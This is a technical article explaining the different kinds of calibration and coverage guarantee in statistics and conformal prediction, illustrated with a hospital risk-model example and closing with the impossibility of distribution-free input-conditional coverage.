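# Marginal and conditional calibration: what can be guaranteed without distributional assumptions

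## What a calibration guarantee averages over

A predictive model is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches how often the outcomes occur. If a model gives many patients a 30% risk of a complication, and about 30% of those patients have one, the model is calibrated at that value. Similarly, if a model outputs ranges instead of probabilities, the ranges labelled 90% should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Both are statements about averages, and most of the subject concerns which cases the average includes. It may include every patient a hospital sees, the patients who received the same prediction, one age band, or only people identical in every recorded respect. A model that is well calibrated on average over a broad group can be poorly calibrated for a narrower group within it.

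The idea of calibration developed in weather forecasting. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme of rain probabilities in 1965, which produced very large sets of forecasts to compare with the weather. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could produce such probabilities reliably. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, described the check in the form still in use, which is to collect all the days on which the forecast was close to 30%, find the proportion on which it rained, and repeat for other values. He applied the same check to ranges, such as a 75% interval for the day's maximum temperature in Denver. He also proved that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must be certain in advance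 that he will turn out calibrated in the long run, which no realistic forecaster believes about himself. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, replied that no choice of prior beliefs guarantees calibration for all possible data. A guarantee therefore needs a basis other than the forecaster's own confidence, and the methods that follow use labelled cases held back for the purpose, plus an assumption about how those cases relate to new ones.

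### Inputs, outcomes and the calibration set

The input X is everything recorded about a case, such as a patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results. The outcome Y may be a quantity, such as a fall in blood pressure, or it may be 0 or 1, where 1 means a complication. A model f, trained earlier on other data, turns the input into a prediction f(X). When Y is 0 or 1, f(X) is a number between 0 and 1 that users would like to read as a probability, and E[Y], the mean of Y, is the proportion of cases in which the complication occurs.

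Suppose a hospital has such a model and 1,000 further patients whose outcomes it knows. It keeps these patients out of training and uses them only to adjust or certify the model's output. They form the calibration set, of size n = 1,000. The next patient to arrive, with a known input and an unknown outcome, is case n + 1. Training is already finished, so f is a fixed function. The only randomness is in which patients are in the calibration set and which patient arrives next.

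A guarantee for the new patient requires an assumption relating that patient to the 1,000 past ones. The familiar assumption is that all 1,001 are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one distribution, but the weaker assumption of exchangeability often suffices. The cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, so that if the 1,001 records were shuffled, nobody could tell from their contents which belonged to the new patient. Drawing patients without replacement from a finite register gives exchangeable cases that are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the smaller example of two 0/1 outcomes that agree with probability 1/4 and differ with probability 3/4, with 0-then-1 exactly as likely as 1-then-0. The outcomes are dependent, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.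 Exchangeability fails when the order of the records matters. For example, if the hospital bought a new scanner or began admitting sicker patients after it assembled the calibration set, the newest record will tend to differ from the rest.

A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution the data might have, given only that the cases are i.i.d. or exchangeable. It doesn't require the data to be normally distributed, or the outcome to vary smoothly with the input, as much of nonparametric statistics assumes. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that distribution-free guarantees for prediction sets also hold regardless of the model's quality, and at the actual sample size rather than only as the sample grows to infinity. A poor model leads to wide sets, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

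### Three levels of calibration for probabilities

The least demanding requirement is that predictions be right on average over everybody:

E[f(X)] = E[Y].

Clinical researchers call this mean calibration, or calibration-in-the-large. If 30% of the hospital's patients have the complication, the predicted risks must average 30%. Very bad predictions can meet this requirement. If a model gives half the patients a 20% risk and the other half a 40% risk, but the true rates are 40% and 20% respectively, its predictions still average 30% even though it assigns the higher risk to the lower-risk half.

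Prediction-conditional calibration rules this out by looking separately at each value the model outputs:

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X),

where the vertical bar reads "given". Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 20% must have the complication, and likewise at every other value. This is what people usually mean when they call a model calibrated without further qualification.

Input-conditional calibration asks for the right number at every input:

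E[Y | X] = f(X).

Here the average is only over patients who share the same X. This condition implies prediction-conditional calibration, because predictions that are right at each input are still right on average over all the inputs that received the same prediction. Averaging again over the predictions gives mean calibration. Neither implication holds in reverse. The back-to-front model shows that mean calibration does not imply prediction-conditional calibration. The more important failure is that prediction-conditional calibration does not imply calibration at each X, which an example with two groups shows.

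Suppose 1,000 patients represent the hospital's population, and 900 have a true risk of 25% while 100 have a true risk of 75%. The model gives every one of them 30%. The expected number of complications is 225 in the large group and 75 in the small one, for a total of 300, or 30%, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated given the prediction. But in the small group it is off by 45 percentage points, implying 30 complications when 75 are expected. In the large group it implies 270 instead of 225, and this overestimate of 45 cancels the underestimate in the small group. Comparing predictions with outcomes alone cannot reveal the problem, however many patients the hospital follows, because every patient gets the same prediction and the overall complication rate matches it. Detecting the problem requires looking at X, for example by checking calibration within each group on a chosen list. The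 version of this requirement that allows groups to overlap is called multicalibration.

A patient's "true risk", E[Y | X], is the complication rate among patients with the same recorded input, so it depends on what the hospital records. If a new blood test split the 75% group into patients at 95% and patients at 55%, their true risks would change even though their health had not. Dawid went further and doubted that a "true" probability of rain on a given day was a practically meaningful notion, since it requires a set of days alike in all relevant respects and forecasters might not agree on which days those are. He thought it was better to see a probability forecast as an estimate of the event itself.

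Medical statisticians use a hierarchy from Van Calster and colleagues that calls prediction-conditional calibration "moderate" and input-conditional calibration "strong". According to *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023), Van Calster and colleagues hold that strong calibration is neither achievable nor strictly desirable, and that risk models should be judged on moderate calibration. A related mathematical result is that when inputs never repeat, no finite sample can establish strong calibration without further assumptions. Researchers who apply the hierarchy therefore use tolerances. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) counts a model as mean-calibrated if its average prediction is within one percentage point of the target. Moderate calibration also requires the intercept and slope of the calibration line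 to fall within set limits and the average calibration error to be at most 1.5 points. Approximately strong calibration further requires the 90th percentile of the error to be at most 3 points. The study's designers know the true risks because they simulated the data, but a hospital would not know them.

### Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative

The two-group forecast belongs to a large family. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, characterise every perfectly calibrated forecast for a 0/1 outcome. A function f is perfectly calibrated if and only if there is some function g of the input for which

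f(x) = E[Y | g(X) = g(x)].

The function g sorts patients into bins, and the forecast gives each patient the complication rate of their bin. This forecast is calibrated for any choice of g.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose f has this form. Then f(X) depends on the input only through g(X), so patients with the same prediction make up one bin or several bins with equal rates. Averaging the outcome over them means averaging it within each bin first and then across bins:

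E[Y | f(X)] = E[ E[Y | g(X)] | f(X) ] = E[ f(X) | f(X) ] = f(X).

For the other direction, start from a calibrated f and let g be f itself. The formula then just restates the definition of calibration.

If g puts everyone in the same bin, the forecast is the base rate E[Y] for everyone. If g keeps the whole input, the forecast is the true individual risk E[Y | X]. These two extremes and every forecast between them are perfectly calibrated. In the hospital example, suppose a crude screening rule flags 200 patients, including all 100 at high risk. The rate is then 50% among the flagged patients and 25% among the rest.

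| What the sorting rule uses | Calibrated forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% for all 1,000 | 0.2100 |
| The crude flag | 50% for 200, 25% for 800 | 0.2000 |
| True group membership | 75% for 100, 25% for 900 | 0.1875 |

Mean squared error is the average of (f(X) − Y)², so lower is better. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) splits an average score of this kind into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast, here 0.21, and discrimination is the improvement on that score from telling cases apart. All three forecasts have zero miscalibration and differ only in discrimination, which is 0, 0.01 and 0.0225.

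Calibration therefore does not measure how informative a forecast is. Dawid remarked that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but of little use. The usual remedy in forecasting is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, whatever the outcomes. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that people generally accept calibration as a requirement, but not everyone agrees that sharpness is also needed.

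The hospital has to estimate even the base rate, so it cannot know the exact value. With 1,000 patients and a rate of 30%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues therefore relax the definition of calibration. They call a forecast approximately calibrated, with tolerance ε and exception rate α, if |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − α.

### Coverage of prediction sets

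A prediction set C(X) is a set of outcomes, often an interval, that should contain Y. Marginal coverage at level 1 − α means

P( Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) ) ≥ 1 − α,

with α = 0.1 for a target of 90%. The subscript marks the new patient. Group-conditional coverage makes the same promise inside each group G on a list fixed in advance:

P( Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) | X_{n+1} ∈ G ) ≥ 1 − α.

Input-conditional coverage makes it at every single input value x:

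P( Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) | X_{n+1} = x ) ≥ 1 − α.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the gap between marginal and conditional coverage with a doctor who tells a patient to expect, based on their age, family history and symptoms, a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. Under 95% marginal coverage, such statements are right for 95% of patients. They could be wrong for every patient under 25 if coverage among older patients is high enough to compensate. Because the doctor says the range is based on the patient's age, it sounds like a guarantee conditional on the inputs. No useful method can provide that guarantee without distributional assumptions when inputs never repeat.

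In the hospital, let coverage be 95% in the group that makes up 90% of the population and 45% in the group that makes up the other 10%. Then

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%.

The target is met, even though more than half of the small group get a set that does not contain their outcome. An ordinary model can produce this. Suppose everyone gets an interval of the same width, and prediction errors follow a bell curve centred on zero in both groups. The figures above then arise when errors in the small group spread a little over three times as widely as in the large one.

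If a group makes up a fraction δ of the population, all of the permitted misses might fall inside it, so its miscoverage can be as high as α/δ, or 100% if α/δ exceeds one. A 90% marginal guarantee (α = 0.1) therefore ensures no coverage above zero for a group that makes up 10% of the population, and at least 80% coverage for a group that makes up half. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a milder case in which a method with a nominal error rate of 5% errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and observes that both could object to calling 5% the probability of error.

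Coverage, like calibration, is easy to achieve with uninformative predictions. A set of all possible outcomes contains the true outcome for every patient, so it has full coverage in every group. Vovk therefore pairs validity (coverage at the stated level) with efficiency (small sets). He also considers coverage conditional on the outcome, for example measured separately among patients who have the complication and those who do not. This matters when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other.

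### One calibration set or the average over many

The probability in all three coverage definitions also averages over something that has nothing to do with the patient. It runs over every calibration set the hospital might have drawn, and the hospital draws only one. Once it has, the coverage it will achieve over all future patients is

P( Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) | calibration set ),

a fixed number that would have been different with another 1,000 patients. One draw might give 91% and another 89%. Marginal coverage promises that these numbers average at least 90% over draws. It leaves open, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, that an unusual calibration set could lead to misses on nearly all future cases.

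Calibration-set-conditional coverage is the coverage on future patients for the calibration set actually in use. Under a guarantee of this kind, that coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the calibration set. Many papers call it training-conditional coverage. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2022) find that some prediction-set methods achieve it and that others cannot be guaranteed to do so without further assumptions. Exchangeability is enough for marginal coverage, but the guarantees that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for a single calibration set require i.i.d. cases, because the distribution of the calibration errors has to be close to the true one.

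Conditioning on the calibration set is easily confused with conditioning on the input, since both are called "conditional coverage", and Barber and colleagues distinguish them in a footnote. Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose a method uses the digits in the calibration records to make a random choice. With probability 90% it outputs the set of all outcomes for every future patient, and otherwise it always outputs the empty set. At each input x, its coverage averaged over calibration sets is exactly 90%, so it satisfies input-conditional coverage. Yet at one hospital in ten, its sets will never contain a patient's outcome. Conversely, the two-group hospital's calibration set may give exactly 90% coverage over all future patients while coverage for the small group stays at 45%.

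### "Marginal calibration" and other clashes of terms

Some machine-learning papers use "marginal calibration" to mean calibration on average over the population, as the phrase "marginal coverage" would suggest, although forecasters had already given the term another meaning. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024), for example, contrasts marginal calibration, over the whole population, with conditional calibration, over subsets defined by features, and treats individual calibration as ideal but impractical.

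Gneiting and Resin work with forecasts that are whole distributions. F(y) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y, and F varies from case to case. Such a forecast is marginally calibrated if

E[F(y)] = P(Y ≤ y) for every y.

Under this condition, the average of the predictive distributions over all cases equals the distribution of outcomes. For a 0/1 outcome, F(0) is the predicted probability of no complication, 1 − f(X), so at y = 0 the condition reduces to E[f(X)] = E[Y]. This is mean calibration, and the model that swapped high-risk and low-risk patients satisfies it.

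The forecasters' term closest to marginal coverage is probabilistic calibration, not marginal calibration. A forecast is probabilistically calibrated if the values F(Y), found by evaluating each predictive distribution function F at its outcome Y, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For continuous outcomes, intervals between predicted quantiles then contain the outcome at the stated rates. Discrete outcomes need some randomisation to break ties. Neither marginal nor probabilistic calibration implies the other. One of Gneiting and Resin's examples is a "lopsided" forecast that puts too much weight above the centre on half of the occasions and too much below it on the other half. The distortions cancel when the distributions are pooled, so the forecast is marginally calibrated, but the values F(Y) are not evenly spread.

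At the top of their hierarchy stands auto-calibration: given the entire predictive distribution, the outcome follows that distribution. It implies both of the weaker properties. Between them lie conditional versions of each, such as threshold calibration, under which, among all cases given the same probability of staying below a threshold t, the outcome stays below t with that frequency. With a 0/1 outcome much of this structure collapses, and auto-calibration, probabilistic calibration and prediction-conditional calibration are all the same thing. Three possible outcomes are enough to pull them apart. Gneiting and Resin let a forecaster issue each of three forecasts a third of the time:

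| Forecast for low, middle, high | Actual probabilities |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

This forecaster is both marginally and probabilistically calibrated, but when it assigns a 50% probability to the middle outcome, that outcome happens 80% of the time.

The hierarchy does not include calibration conditional on the input X. Gneiting and Resin deliberately leave X out, following Dawid's principle that an evaluation should use only the forecasts and the outcomes. By that standard, the hospital model that gives everyone 30% is auto-calibrated, which is the strongest form of calibration in the hierarchy, and the evaluation does not detect the 45-point error for the small group. Other literatures condition on the input under other names. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) contrasts "individual"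 calibration with "average" calibration, which forecasters call probabilistic calibration. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) uses "group calibration" for the compromise of checking pre-specified subsets.

| Guarantee | Cases in the average | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean calibration | Everyone | Calibration-in-the-large; for 0/1 outcomes, the forecasters' marginal calibration |
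| Prediction-conditional calibration | Cases with the same predicted probability | Calibration; moderate calibration; for 0/1 outcomes, auto-calibration |
| Input-conditional calibration | Cases with the same input | Strong calibration; individual calibration |
| Marginal coverage | Everyone, over all calibration sets | Unconditional validity |
| Input-conditional coverage | Cases with the same input, over all calibration sets | Conditional coverage; object-conditional validity; test-conditional coverage |
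| Calibration-set-conditional coverage | Everyone, for one calibration set | Training-conditional coverage or validity |

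## Getting prediction sets that are right on average

Marginal coverage is the easiest of these guarantees to obtain. The standard method is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It splits the labelled cases into a training set and a calibration set. It works with any trained model and needs only the model's errors on the calibration set.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

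1. Train the model f on the training cases, and choose a score s(x, y) that is larger the worse the outcome y fits the prediction at x. For a quantity such as blood pressure, the usual score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
2. Compute the scores of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold q̂.
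4. For a new case, form the set of all outcomes whose score is at most q̂:

C(X_{n+1}) = { y : s(X_{n+1}, y) ≤ q̂ }.

With 1,000 calibration patients and a target of 90%, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 900.9, so the hospital uses the 901st smallest score. Suppose it predicts the fall in blood pressure and its 901st smallest error is 8 mmHg. Every patient's interval then extends 8 mmHg on each side of the prediction, so a patient with a predicted fall of 12 mmHg gets the interval from 4 to 20 mmHg.

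The same steps work for a 0/1 outcome. The score can be one minus the probability that the model gives to the outcome. If q̂ is 0.8, the set includes every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 20%. A patient with a 10% risk of a complication gets the set "no complication", while a patient with a 30% risk gets both outcomes, so the set doesn't predict whether the complication will occur.

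Any score gives the same coverage guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because it determines the size and shape of the sets. For example, dividing each error by an estimate of its typical size at that input gives wider intervals to patients whose outcomes are harder to predict.

### Why the new score's rank is enough

The proof uses only the rank of the new patient's score. Suppose that no two scores are equal. The score function is fixed after training, so the scores of the n + 1 patients are exchangeable because the patients are. The new patient's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

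The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is at most q̂. This happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1. If it is, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it. If it isn't, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and q̂ is one of them. The probability of coverage is therefore k/(n + 1), and since rounding up adds less than one to (1 − α)(n + 1),

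1 − α ≤ P( Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) ) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

For the hospital, the exact coverage is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound may fail. For example, if every patient had the same score, the set would always contain the outcome. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound.

The "+ 1" in the formula matters most when there are few calibration cases. With 10 patients, the formula sets the threshold at the 10th smallest score, and a new patient's score falls below it with probability 10/11, or 91%. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the 9th smallest score, which covers nine of the ten calibration patients but covers a new patient with probability only 9/11, or 82%. With eight patients, even the largest score is too low, because a new score exceeds it one time in nine, more often than the permitted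 10%. With fewer than nine patients, the method therefore sets q̂ to infinity, and the interval includes every possible outcome.

The upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed the target, but it doesn't limit the width of the intervals. A bad model still produces wide intervals, though they are no wider than fixed-width intervals around its predictions need to be to reach the target coverage.

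### What one hospital with one calibration set gets

The 90.01% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. If the cases are i.i.d., we can also calculate how far the coverage from a single calibration set is likely to be from that average.

Let F(t) be the probability that a new patient's score is at most t. Once the hospital has set its threshold q̂, its coverage over all future patients is F(q̂). If the scores have any continuous distribution, applying F to them gives independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage F(q̂) is then the k-th smallest of these n uniform numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) proves that when the scores can tie, coverage is at least as likely to exceed any given level as it would be under this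 Beta distribution.

For the hospital, this distribution is Beta(901, 100), with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. The table gives the corresponding figures for other calibration set sizes. Its last column uses a simpler bound, exp(−2nγ²), on the probability that coverage falls short of the target by more than γ.

| Calibration cases | Score used | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets reach | The same, from the simpler bound |
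|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 9.0 points | 71.7% | 49.2% |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points | 88.4% | 86.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,001st | 0.3 points | 89.5% | 88.8% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends 1,000 calibration cases as enough for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) gives the same rule of thumb because about 96% of calibration sets of that size give coverage between 88% and 92%. Still, about 48% of hospitals that follow the procedure correctly will get coverage somewhat below the 90% target.

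The simpler bound goes back to Vovk, and *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a short proof. Take the point below which at most a fraction 1 − α − γ of all future scores lie. The threshold can fall below this point only if at least a fraction 1 − α of the calibration scores do too. The proportion in the calibration set would then exceed the true proportion by at least γ, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the probability of this to exp(−2nγ²).

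The bound is convenient but loose. At n = 1,000, it allows a 45% probability of a shortfall of more than two points, while the Beta distribution gives about 2%. The bound does not depend on α, even though a proportion near 90% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. Duchi also proves a sharper version in which the shortfall scales with √(α(1 − α)/n). If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of failure at n = 1,000, the sharper bound limits the shortfall to 2.8 points, compared with 3.9 from the simpler bound and 1.6 from the Beta distribution. The sharper bound is an improvement only when the sample is reasonably large; at n = 100, both bounds give about 12 points.

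A hospital that wants 95% confidence that its own calibration set will give at least 90% coverage can choose a higher threshold. By the Beta calculation, the 916th smallest score is enough, which raises average coverage to 91.5%. The simpler bound would require the 940th, which widens the intervals for no real gain. Statisticians have called sets with this two-part guarantee tolerance regions since the 1940s, and machine-learning papers call the guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

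Checking coverage on new patients adds more noise. If the hospital tests its intervals on another 1,000 patients, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points around 90%, so an observed coverage of 88.5% is no evidence of a mistake. The choice of calibration set and the choice of test patients contribute roughly equally to this variation. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) draws attention to the variation due to the test patients.

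None of these figures apply when cases are exchangeable but not independent. Suppose a register contains 1,001 patients and the hospital draws 1,000 of them at random for calibration. The remaining patient is exchangeable with the rest, so marginal coverage is still 90.01%. But the calibration set determines who that patient is, so coverage given that set is either 100% or zero.

### Full conformal prediction can fail on one training set in ten

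Split conformal prediction holds back labelled cases that could have improved the model. Full conformal prediction uses all n labelled cases for both training and calibration. For each candidate outcome y, it adds the new patient to the data as if y were the true outcome, retrains the model on all n + 1 cases, and keeps y if the new patient's score is among the k smallest. When y is the true outcome, the method handles the new patient's case exactly like the others, so the rank argument applies and guarantees marginal coverage, provided that the training algorithm ignores the order of the cases. However, the method requires retraining the model for every candidate outcome.

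Correct coverage on average over training sets does not guarantee correct coverage for a single training set. Bian and Barber prove that for any distribution in which inputs never repeat, there is a training algorithm for which full conformal prediction has almost no coverage on a fraction of training sets that approaches α as n grows. Their algorithm assigns each input a position on a circle and adds up the positions of the training patients. When α is 10%, the total lands in a chosen arc for about one training set in ten. The model then predicts an extremely high value for any new patient but zero for most of the training patients, so their errors look small. As a result, the interval contains only outcomes so high that almost no patient has them. On the other nine training sets in ten, coverage is close to 100%, which keeps the average at 90%.

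In exact terms, coverage is at most 1/n² with probability at least α − 6√(log n / n). At α = 0.1, this lower bound is negative for n = 1,000 and stays negative until n reaches about 38,000, so the theorem doesn't establish that a hospital with 1,000 patients risks coverage this low. But it does rule out any general guarantee of near-target coverage for most training sets, even very large ones.

Split conformal prediction avoids the problem because, once the model is fixed, the calibration scores are independent, so their distribution approaches the true one as their number grows. In full conformal prediction, every score depends on every case through the retrained model. Bian and Barber prove the same negative result for the jackknife+, which leaves out one case at a time. They prove a weak positive result for CV+, which leaves out one of K equal parts at a time. With 1,000 cases in ten parts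 and 95% confidence, their bound guarantees coverage of only about 47%.

How much this matters depends on the training algorithm. Gibbs and Candès (2025), in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, call the clock-face algorithm "quite unnatural". They study linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, in the difficult setting where the number of input variables grows in proportion to the number of cases. They show that the coverage of full conformal prediction on a single training set converges to the target in this setting. Comparing a new patient's error with the training errors instead leaves coverage too low, however large the sample, because the model has overfitted. Their theory assumes, among other things, that the true relationship is linear, so it is not distribution-free.

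Liang and Barber take a more general approach in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023). They assume that the algorithm is stable, meaning that a few extra training cases barely change its predictions, and they widen the set slightly. According to *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026), most existing guarantees of this kind for full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ still require stability assumptions. A hospital that cannot be sure its algorithm is stable has a good reason to prefer the split method, even though splitting leaves less data for training.

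### What average coverage implies about single inputs

No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input when inputs never repeat. But an average of 90% limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives this limit using two classical inequalities.

The first is Markov's. Let P(x) be the coverage at input x, averaged over calibration sets. The miss rate 1 − P(x) is never negative, and its average over inputs is at most α. If more than a fraction δ of patients had inputs with miss rates above α/δ, those patients alone would push the average above α. So at least a fraction 1 − δ of patients have inputs where

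P(x) ≥ 1 − α/δ.

A 90% target guarantees coverage of at least 80% for half of the patients and at least 50% for four fifths, but for nine tenths the guaranteed minimum is zero. The arithmetic is the same as when one small group has all the permitted misses, except that the poorly covered patients need not form a group that anyone has identified.

The second inequality, Cantelli's, also uses V, the variance of coverage across inputs. For α below one half, at least a fraction 1 − δ of patients have inputs where

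P(x) ≥ 1 − α − √( V(1 − δ)/δ ).

If nothing is known about V, we have to use its largest possible value, α(1 − α), which is 0.09 at a 90% target. The bound then guarantees four fifths of patients only 30% coverage, compared with 50% from Markov's bound. This distribution-free form never improves on Markov's bound, because it is weaker whenever δ is larger than α, and neither bound rises above zero when δ is α or smaller.

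Cantelli's inequality is useful when V is known to be small. In the hospital where coverage is 95% for nine tenths of the patients and 45% for the remaining tenth, V is 0.0225. With δ = 0.1, Cantelli's bound is 90% − 45% = 45%, exactly the coverage of the small group, while Markov's bound is zero. In practice V must be estimated, and Colombo acknowledges that no finite sample can bound the error of that estimate without further assumptions.

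These guarantees still average over calibration sets. For a single calibration set, Colombo replaces α with α + γ and adds exp(−2nγ²) to the probability of failure. With 1,000 calibration patients and γ = 0.04, this gives at least 30% coverage with a probability of about 76% over inputs and calibration sets together. The Beta distribution of overall coverage gives a stronger guarantee. It shows that 95% of calibration sets reach overall coverage of 88.4%, and at each hospital with such a set, Markov's inequality guarantees at least 42% coverage for four fifths of patients. These are all worst-case bounds, and actual coverage may vary far less between patients.

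### Shorter intervals are not always better

Researchers usually compare methods by both coverage and average length. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a useless change can improve this pair of measures.

They give the example of two doctors who estimate recovery times and accept 60% coverage. Past data show that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells three quarters of his patients, chosen at random, "zero to five years", and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Bob's coverage is 0.75 × 80% = 60%, the same as Alice's, but his intervals average 3.75 years and hers average 4. By the usual measures Bob is the better forecaster, even though a quarter of his patients get a worthless answer.

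The paper's general recipe, the "Prejudicial Trick", works with any conformal method. With probability 1 − p it returns an empty set or a single point, and otherwise it returns the method's set at the higher coverage level (1 − α)/p. Average coverage stays at 1 − α, and average length falls if the sets at the higher level are only slightly wider. In one simulation, where the errors clustered far above and far below the prediction, the trick with p = 0.96 reduced the average length of 90% intervals from 22.9 to 22.6 without lowering measured coverage.

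The trick does not reduce the average width of the intervals when errors follow a bell curve centred on the prediction. In that case, going from 90% to 93.75% coverage widens the interval by 13%, which outweighs the saving from leaving 4% of the sets empty. The trick does reduce the average width when the model is wrong in a way that leaves few errors near zero, and a hospital cannot assume that its model has no such faults.

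Checking coverage at individual inputs does not expose the trick either. If the original method achieves whatever coverage level is requested at a given input, the altered method still has 90% coverage there, averaged over its random choice. Min and colleagues therefore propose also measuring interval stability, which is how much the set for one input changes when the algorithm runs again. They accept some randomness, since legitimate methods also use it to break ties or train models. They advise finding out where a reported reduction in length comes from.

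### When exchangeability fails

If the new patient differs systematically from the calibration patients, the rank of the new score is no longer uniform, so the first step of the proof fails. Suppose prediction errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a new scanner makes them spread 20% more widely. The hospital's old threshold then covers about 83% of new patients instead of 90%. If the spread doubles, coverage drops to 59%. A larger calibration set of old patients doesn't help, because it only estimates the outdated threshold more precisely. If the errors become smaller instead, the intervals are wider than necessary.

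If the calibration cases are i.i.d. and the new patient comes independently from a different distribution, coverage can fall below 1 − α by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The hospital cannot learn this difference from old records alone. When the change is a known covariate shift, weighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee.

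The hospital can also break exchangeability even if its patients don't change. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of someone who has two trained models, picks the one with the lower error on the calibration set, and then uses the same set to compute the threshold. Because the model was chosen for its low error on the calibration patients, its errors tend to be smaller on them than on a new patient, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. To keep the guarantee, the hospital must choose between the models using the training data or a separate set of patients, before it computes any calibration scores.

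## Why coverage cannot be promised at every input

Split conformal prediction guarantees average coverage for any distribution of patients. A patient might want the same guarantee for people with exactly their age, symptoms and test results. When inputs never repeat, a method can guarantee this only by giving prediction sets too large to be useful. Lei and Wasserman proved this for numerical outcomes in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), and Vovk gave a version that also applies to outcomes with finitely many values.

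### The impossibility theorem

An input is an atom if it has positive probability, so that other patients with exactly the same record will eventually appear. All other inputs are nonatomic. Suppose a method has input-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every data distribution and almost every input, meaning that the exceptions have total probability zero. Then, for any distribution, the prediction set for a numerical outcome at almost every nonatomic input has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α over calibration sets, so its expected length is infinite. If the outcome has finitely many possible values, the set at almost every nonatomic input includes each value with probability at least 1 − α. For a 0/1 outcome and a 90% target, the set therefore contains at least 1.8 of the two values on average.

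The proof changes the population where the calibration set almost certainly has no patients. The version below assumes 1,000 calibration patients, a 90% target and no atoms.

1. Divide the possible inputs into regions that each have a probability of at most one in a million, and pick one of them, E. The chance that any of the 1,000 calibration patients falls in E is at most 0.1%.
2. Pick any outcome y, however absurd, such as a fall in blood pressure of 5,000 mmHg. Imagine a second population that matches the real one except that every patient in E has the outcome y.
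3. The guarantee holds for every distribution, so it holds in the second population. For almost every x in E, the set C(x) must therefore contain y with probability at least 90%.
4. The two populations produce the same calibration sets unless a calibration patient falls in E, and C(x) depends only on x and the calibration set. So in the real population, C(x) contains y with probability at least 89.9%.
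5. Smaller regions bring this figure as close to 90% as we like, and the argument works for every region and every y.

It follows that C(x), averaged over calibration sets, covers at least 90% of any interval from −B to B. When C(x) has finite length, the share of the interval it covers falls towards zero as B grows. The average can therefore stay at or above 90% only if C(x) has infinite length for at least 90% of calibration sets.

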